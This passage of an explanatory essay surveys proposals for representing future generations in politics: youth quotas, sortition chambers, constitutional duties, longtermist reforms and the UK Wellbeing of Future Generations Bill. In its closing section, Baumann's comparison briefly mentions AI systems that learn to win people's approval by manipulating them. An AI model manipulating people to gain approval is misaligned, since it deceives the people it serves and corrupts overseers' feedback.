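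According to Rutsche, Bidadanure gives two main reasons. The first is that young people have a "higher stake" in the future and are "more concerned" by it, and the second is that a parliament with a wider range of ages should be better at solving complex problems. Rutsche finds the difference between the two quoted phrases unclear. "Higher stake" could refer to how long a policy will affect someone, and "more concerned" to what she cares about.

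The claim about stakes is strong for pensions, because a member who was 25 in 2026 would turn 65 in 2066 and the reform would affect most of her working life. Her stake in the distant future is much weaker, since she would be 99 in 2100 and nuclear waste will remain dangerous long after that. Karnein and Roser's doubt about the young and climate policy also applies here.

A youth quota would help the distant future only if young legislators also care more about people who will live after them. Bidadanure's argument needs evidence of that, but little research addresses it directly. Lindholm, Rapeli and von Schoultz point out in *Does it pay to think about the future?* (2023) that studies of future-oriented policy have concentrated on voters and institutions and given less attention to politicians' attitudes. Young politicians also have careers to protect and elections to win. On the available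 evidence, quotas are easier to defend as fairness between people alive today than as representation of the unborn. The Finnish speech study offers some hope for a different approach, since it suggests that a legislator's role can change what she talks about, whatever her age.

### A chamber chosen by lot

Under a quota or Caney's committee, legislators would still need to win the next election. Rutsche describes a proposal by MacKenzie to add a chamber free of this pressure, made up of citizens drawn at random from the whole population. Its membership would change frequently, and it would deal with all kinds of legislation, not just bills about the future. It would have mostly "soft power", influencing the elected chamber rather than overruling it.

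The proposal is attractive because members would not have to finance campaigns or seek re-election. They could say openly that the pension freeze will double workers' contributions without fearing that pensioners will vote them out. The chamber would therefore address dependence on voters and donors, two causes of short-termism that Caney's package leaves largely untouched. MacKenzie concludes that it would be "well-positioned to help counterbalance" the short-term tendencies of elected chambers, and Rutsche finds the argument rather persuasive.

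But freedom from elections does not give anyone a reason to care about the future. González-Ricoy makes this point about independent officials, and it applies equally to citizens chosen by lot, who may be as impatient as other voters. Nobody can vote them out for bad advice, and rapid turnover might make matters worse, because members will have left before their advice succeeds or fails.

MacKenzie's case therefore depends on what happens when the members talk to one another. In their chapter, Simon Niemeyer and Julia Jennstål argue for optimism about deliberation in mini-publics, which are groups of randomly selected citizens who study and discuss an issue. Many people say they care about future generations but don't act accordingly, and Niemeyer and Jennstål think deliberation can narrow this gap. They want mini-publics to provide "discursive representation", which means making sure that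 arguments about future people's interests are heard. These arguments don't depend on knowing which individuals will exist, so this kind of representation avoids part of the non-identity problem.

Rutsche reports that Niemeyer and Jennstål acknowledge this works only if participants are "open to all relevant arguments", but think this is realistic. Such openness is more plausible in a small group that studies one question than in a permanent chamber that deals with every bill, because lobbyists would have more reason to court the chamber's members, who would also have less time for each subject. Giving the chamber only soft power limits the harm it could do, but the elected majority could then ignore it, just as it could ignore Caney's committee.

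### Putting duties to the future in the constitution

Caney argues that courts can enforce only the laws that legislators have already made, so a country needs a far-sighted parliament before its judges can help future generations. González-Ricoy considers what such a parliament might put in the constitution. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) found that 15 of the 27 members of the European Union already have constitutions that commit them to protecting future generations, mostly in relation to the environment.

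In Rutsche's summary, González-Ricoy argues that such provisions can reduce short-termism in three ways. They make a long-term policy harder to abandon, they make its outcome less uncertain, and they give citizens a shared standard to coordinate around. Suppose a constitution required the pension system to stay solvent for fifty years and could be amended only by two thirds of a 150-member parliament. A government that wanted to freeze the pension age would then risk defeat in court unless it could find 100 votes for an amendment. Knowing this, workers might accept higher contributions today, trusting later governments to keep the bargain, as the survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews suggest. If the government broke the rule, newspapers, unions and voters would recognise the breach and could expect others to object too. Over time, the provision might also change what citizens think they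 owe their successors.

The provision's strength depends on its enforcement. Courts in the Philippines, Chile and the Netherlands have enforced long-term environmental duties, but González-Ricoy notes that judges have generally left such questions to legislatures, because environmental decisions involve difficult trade-offs. A party with enough seats can also rewrite the constitution, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

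A provision that does last raises a problem that worried Thomas Jefferson and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. González-Ricoy explains in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* that a constitution can impose the founders' will on later people and so reduce their generational sovereignty, which is their ability to live under rules they have chosen. Ludvig Beckman, who co-wrote the chapter on an ombudsman, denies that there is a conflict. He argues that "only the future can enforce the law of the future", so a law binds later people only if they uphold it themselves.

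Gosseries, in his chapter on generational sovereignty, points out that generations overlap. Suppose younger members hold 90 of the 150 seats and want to repeal the pension rule, while older members hold 60 and want to keep it. The young have a majority but not the 100 votes they need, so some living people are using the rule to bind others. As the old leave, still younger members arrive, and each generation continues to need the agreement of others. The young majority is still not free to change the law, even though Beckman is right that the dead cannot enforce anything. They could replace the whole constitution, but González-Ricoy argues that this option does not make the constraint harmless, just as being able to divorce your wife does not make an intrusive mother-in-law harmless.

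According to Rutsche, Gosseries still argues that most of the book's proposals restrict later generations' sovereignty only to a limited extent, partly because few of them need constitutional protection. This is a good defence of Caney's package, which an ordinary majority could repeal, but not of constitutional provisions, which work because they are hard to change. A better defence of these is that the living also bind their successors by doing nothing. A later parliament could repeal the pension rule with 100 votes, but no majority could undo warming that had already happened or recover borrowed money that earlier governments had already spent.

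González-Ricoy suggests ways to make the restriction more acceptable. A constitution could protect only basic needs, which are unlikely to change, or state general principles that later people can interpret for themselves. Parliament could adopt the provisions only after wide public consultation and with support from several parties. He accepts that these measures reduce the problem without eliminating it. General principles also weaken the certainty that made a constitutional rule attractive. If the constitution required only a "fair" pension system, workers could not be sure that the pension age would keep rising, and judges would have to decide how much one generation may ask of the next.

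## How longtermist writers used the proposals

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter enormously, because so many people may live then. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In November 2019 the philosopher Tyler John posted a list of 33 institutions and policies on the movement's online forum and asked readers to suggest more.

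John gave his post the same title as the book and thanked "this great book!" at the end. He almost certainly meant González-Ricoy and Gosseries's collection, because he attributes the one per cent trade tax to Szabó and takes his conditions for a constitutional provision from González-Ricoy. He also lists proposals that match chapters whose authors he doesn't name, such as youth quotas, an ombudsman without sanctions, and a right for a minority of legislators to stall a bill. Other proposals come from outside the book, such as Bruce Tonn's Court of Generations, which would bring together the US Supreme Court and one citizen from each state to judge whether the country was endangering its future generations.

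John planned to rate each idea on at least four criteria: its value in the very long run, its political feasibility, the risk that other interests would co-opt it, and its power as a symbol for a wider longtermist movement. These four do not include Caney's criterion of moral legitimacy, so an institution could rate highly even if it gave power to unelected people.

Sam Hilton, who was working on similar reforms in Britain, replied that John should rate the evidence for each idea and ignore its symbolism. John accepted the first suggestion and partly accepted the second. Hilton also pointed out that "long-term" in British policy means anything beyond the next three to five years, and John agreed that this timescale was about right for deciding which institutions to consider. A reform could therefore qualify by making a government look ten years ahead, although longtermists care about thousands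 or millions of years.

### Four reforms

John and MacAskill turned this work into four proposals in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. William MacAskill is a philosopher and one of longtermism's best-known advocates. The paper takes its classification of the causes of short-termism from Caney and the book's editors.

They first propose research institutes inside government, and they acknowledge "a considerable debt" to Caney for this proposal. The institutes would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. As with Caney's council, professional associations might choose the researchers.

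The main evidence comes from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful to very useful, and one analysis found that its studies of synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. These figures are good evidence that legislators' staff value technical advice, but they don't show that Congress gave more weight to future people. The staff's approval also didn't stop Congress from abolishing the office.

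The second proposal is a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would serve for about two years on a high salary. Unlike MacKenzie's chamber, it would have the single task of advising the government on behalf of future generations.

John and MacAskill point to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 100 members and began work in 2016. Its deliberations led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and shaped the country's Climate Action Plan. A government may therefore act on the advice of randomly chosen citizens even on bitterly disputed subjects. But abortion law mainly concerns the living, and the Irish members had no mandate to speak for future people. John and MacAskill expect such a mandate to make members more far-sighted. The study of speeches by Finnish legislators gives this some support, but no government had set up a futures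 assembly when John and MacAskill wrote.

Posterity impact statements, the third proposal, extend the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Legislators would have to publish the long-term effects of any bill whose effects last beyond the usual two to four years. In a soft version, the only penalty for a harmful bill would be embarrassment. In a hard version, its sponsors might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. For example, a government that wanted to freeze the pension age would have to publish the cost to workers in 2060 and, under the hard version, might also have to pay towards it now. John and MacAskill show that environmental assessments are common but give no evidence of how often they change a decision.

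The fourth proposal, a much more radical one, is a second legislative chamber that would represent only future generations. No bill could become law without its consent. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later.

In one version, a later chamber sets its predecessors' pensions. Suppose a member joins at 35 in 2030 and the chamber of 2065 decides her pension. The members of 2065 know that the chamber of 2100 will judge them too, so they have a reason to reward decisions with lasting benefits. But this works only if members expect their successors to care about people further ahead. If the members of 2065 think the chamber of 2100 will reward whatever suits people then, they have no financial reason to consider people in 2200. If they expect a government to abolish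 the chamber before 2100, the pensions give them no incentive. Another version ties pensions to measurable targets, but the chamber would help to set these and might choose easy ones.

John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative and would start with the first three. They think the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners show that powerful institutions are still "too partisan to survive an election cycle", citing Jones, O'Brien and Ryan's *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (2018). Rose's later count only partly supports this conclusion, because the weakest bodies disappeared as well.

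### The British bill

John and MacAskill cite a precedent for posterity impact statements, a bill that Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords in January 2020. It would have required public bodies that wanted to change their spending or policy to publish the likely effects on future generations, looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they didn't need to.

The bill did not pass in that session, and Bird returned with a version that replaced a single commissioner with a commission and dropped a duty on companies, according to the long titles in the UK Parliament's records of the *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2020) and its successor (2022).

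The government opposed the new version in June 2021. Lord True, the minister, warned that a commission whose members served for seven years might "embed a particular view of the future" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). He also thought it could let departments "off the hook" by doing their thinking for them. The first objection is reasonable against a commission with enforcement powers, but weak against impact statements. The bill already addressed the second by giving a minister in every department a duty to promote the interests of future generations.

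The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022 and sent it to the Commons, but the session ended before it passed there, according to Parallel Parliament. Bird reintroduced it in July 2022, but it never got beyond its first reading. The bill that John and MacAskill cite therefore never became law, so there is no evidence from Britain on whether its impact assessments would have worked.

Longtermists had some influence on the bill, but the record shows no influence from the book. In the Lords' final debate, Bird said the bill had begun as an imitation of the Welsh Act and thanked the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of members of both houses. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, that group grew largely out of the work by Jones and colleagues. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats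 to humanity's survival, hosted the group's secretariat.

### From duties of justice to numbers of people

Longtermists kept many of the book's proposals but changed the main reason for them. Most of the book's contributors ask what living people owe future people as a matter of justice, while John and MacAskill start from how many future people there may be.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report an estimate that 100 trillion people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for everyone alive today. Even a small chance that people will settle other star systems, or that digital minds will exist, makes the estimate vastly larger. Schmidt and Barrett advise great caution with such figures, but the argument depends only on future people greatly outnumbering us.

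Suppose a policy takes one unit of well-being from each of 8 billion living people and gives a thousandth of a unit to each of 100 trillion future people. The gains total 100 billion units and the losses 8 billion, so a longtermist who simply adds them up will favour the policy. On a sufficiency view, the living may owe future people nothing more if those people will have enough anyway. Other philosophers reject the addition because they don't think many tiny benefits can outweigh a serious loss to one person.

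The two approaches also differ about human extinction. A duty of justice is owed to somebody, but if humanity dies out, there will be no future people for us to have wronged. Longtermists usually consider the loss of all those possible lives very great, so preventing extinction is a central task for them, whereas the book's proposals mostly concern how we treat people who will exist anyway.

Large numbers matter much less if governments discount future benefits. To find what a benefit is worth today, economists divide it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate and *t* is the number of years until it arrives.

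| Annual discount rate | Value today of 1 million in 100 years | Value today of 1 million in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 370,000 | 6,900 |
| 3% | 52,000 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 7,600 | 0.00003 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would not be worth spending one unit today to give people 1 million units in 500 years. But that rate can combine pure time preference (simple impatience) with other reasons for discounting, such as the expectation that later people will be richer.

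A standard formula in economics separates these two. It multiplies the rate of economic growth by a number for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, then adds the rate of pure time preference. With growth of 2 per cent, a multiplier of 1 and pure time preference of 1 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent. Removing pure time preference reduces the rate to 2 per cent, which raises today's value of the million in 100 years from about 52,000 to about 138,000, still far below the full million.

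The growth argument applies to money but not to well-being. A broken leg in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, however rich the patient is. Doubt about whether future people will exist applies to both money and well-being. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

John and MacAskill want posterity impact statements to have no cut-off date and to use zero pure time preference, which means not discounting well-being merely because it lies in the future. Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers, not only longtermists, reject this kind of discounting. Adding up the interests of all future people and letting the total guide policy is more distinctive of longtermism and more disputed.

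### Institutional longtermism and democracy

In their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. They cite González-Ricoy and Gosseries's book, along with John and MacAskill, for examples of institutions that might help.

Some longtermist writers think longtermism may be easier to defend for institutions than for individuals. Someone might have to choose between saving 100 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble would save 1,000 lives on average, but many people find taking it fanatical. A private donor to a longtermist cause may face such a gamble, while a government has a much better chance of making a difference. We also accept that people favour their friends and family,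 but we expect legislators to be impartial.

Schmidt and Barrett are more confident about the next few thousand years than about the next few million. This is because preventing extinction now secures millions of years only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, which is a controversial prediction. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity would complete nine more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that average only to ten.

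Living voters may not want to give distant people this much weight. Schmidt and Barrett consider whether democracy itself requires including future people, either because our decisions affect them or because our laws bind them. They find both arguments uncertain, the first because of the non-identity problem and the second because, as Beckman points out, later people can repeal our laws.

Schmidt and Barrett's stronger argument for democracy is based on its results. Democracies seem to be better at correcting mistakes and resisting capture by elites, and an authoritarian government might lock in bad values for a very long time. They therefore think longtermism is more likely to strengthen this case for democracy than to weaken it. But they also discuss John Halstead's claim that nearly all major theories of democracy favour whatever procedure gives the best results when the stakes are high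 enough. If longtermists are right about the numbers, the stakes are very often that high. Support for democracy would then depend on its record, and a longtermist who came to doubt that record would have little reason left to defend democracy.

Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari reject the attempt at reconciliation. They argue that institutional longtermism needs permanent institutions, irreversible decisions, rule by experts, protection from voters, and priority for future people's interests over present ones. One of their examples is a constitutional rule requiring a 90 per cent majority to change AI safety protocols. A country with all five features might still hold elections, but in their view it would no longer be a democracy.

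A reader replied that a longtermist might want these features but doesn't need them, because a policy that an ordinary majority can repeal may still do some good. The reply is right about John and MacAskill's first three reforms, which leave the final decision with elected politicians. Their second chamber is more open to the criticism because it could block any bill and voters could not remove its members. But the elected chamber would also have a veto, so future people's interests would not automatically win.

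### Objections to the reforms themselves

Tobias Baumann supports the aim of institutions for future generations but doubts that they can achieve much. In *Representing future generations in the political process* (2020), he observes that such bodies are often weak and that constitutional commitments may change little. Germany, for example, made animal protection an official goal of the state in 2002, without significant results. Stronger bodies risk being repealed, and interest groups have more reason to seek control of them, since almost any group can claim that its own programme benefits future people.

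He also raises the dilemma that people who already care about the future may not need a special institution, while people who don't care will not create one. John has replied that the same reasoning would have counted against giving women the vote. The comparison is imperfect because women, unlike future people, could campaign for themselves. John and MacAskill have a better reply, which draws on research suggesting that laws change what people regard as acceptable. A modest institution created by a few committed politicians might then build support for a stronger one, although the end of the Israeli and Hungarian offices shows that this support can fail to develop.

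Baumann's other worry is that nobody knows what people in the distant future will want. He is most hopeful about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices indicate what they expect. Governments could regularly survey people about decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier, and traders could bet now on the answers. A market might show, for instance, that people in 2045 will probably think we did too little about climate change.

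A reader of John's list had suggested going further and giving every citizen shares that pay out in 100 years, according to how highly people then rate our conduct. Other readers objected that an owner could sell her shares just before doing something harmful. They also objected that shareholders in 2119 would have a reason to give high ratings, while the taxpayers funding the payments would have a reason to give low ones.

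Even an accurate forecast of approval could mislead. Baumann imagines a choice between permanently establishing a Red ideology and a Blue one. Whichever we choose, its future adherents will approve. A government could also win approval through propaganda. Baumann would therefore also measure well-being and whether people's judgements are free, but then the living must decide what counts as well-being and freedom. The research institutes are less vulnerable to this objection, because they can report that a policy will double workers' contributions without predicting how future workers will vote.

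John became less hopeful. In April 2023 he released his rough notes and said he did not expect to finish the project. He had found little strong research and few successes, and he now favoured technical measures such as lower discount rates and more technological expertise in government. He thought additional effort would do more good in policy on existential risks, especially those from AI.

### Links to AI governance

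Few writers on AI governance connect it with these proposals, and the links to the book are weak. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on designing new institutions to govern AI, makes the clearest connection. Stix suggests that one type of institution, which would develop policy for governments, should have a mandate that outlasts election cycles and does not depend on the political agenda of the day. She supports this with the failure of most commissioners for future generations, citing Jones and colleagues rather than the book.

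The history doesn't fit her advice very well. The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners already had considerable independence, but politicians still removed or weakened their offices. An AI agency with a long mandate would also need allies willing to defend it.

Other links are weaker. Baumann compares governments that manipulate future approval with AI systems that learn to win people's approval by manipulating them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines whether AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble. One of its test questions is about whether future-generations commissioners and international AI governance bodies fit democratic traditions, and an answer that defends their legitimacy counts as longtermist. The question groups the two kinds of institution as parts of one political programme, but it has no evident connection with the book.
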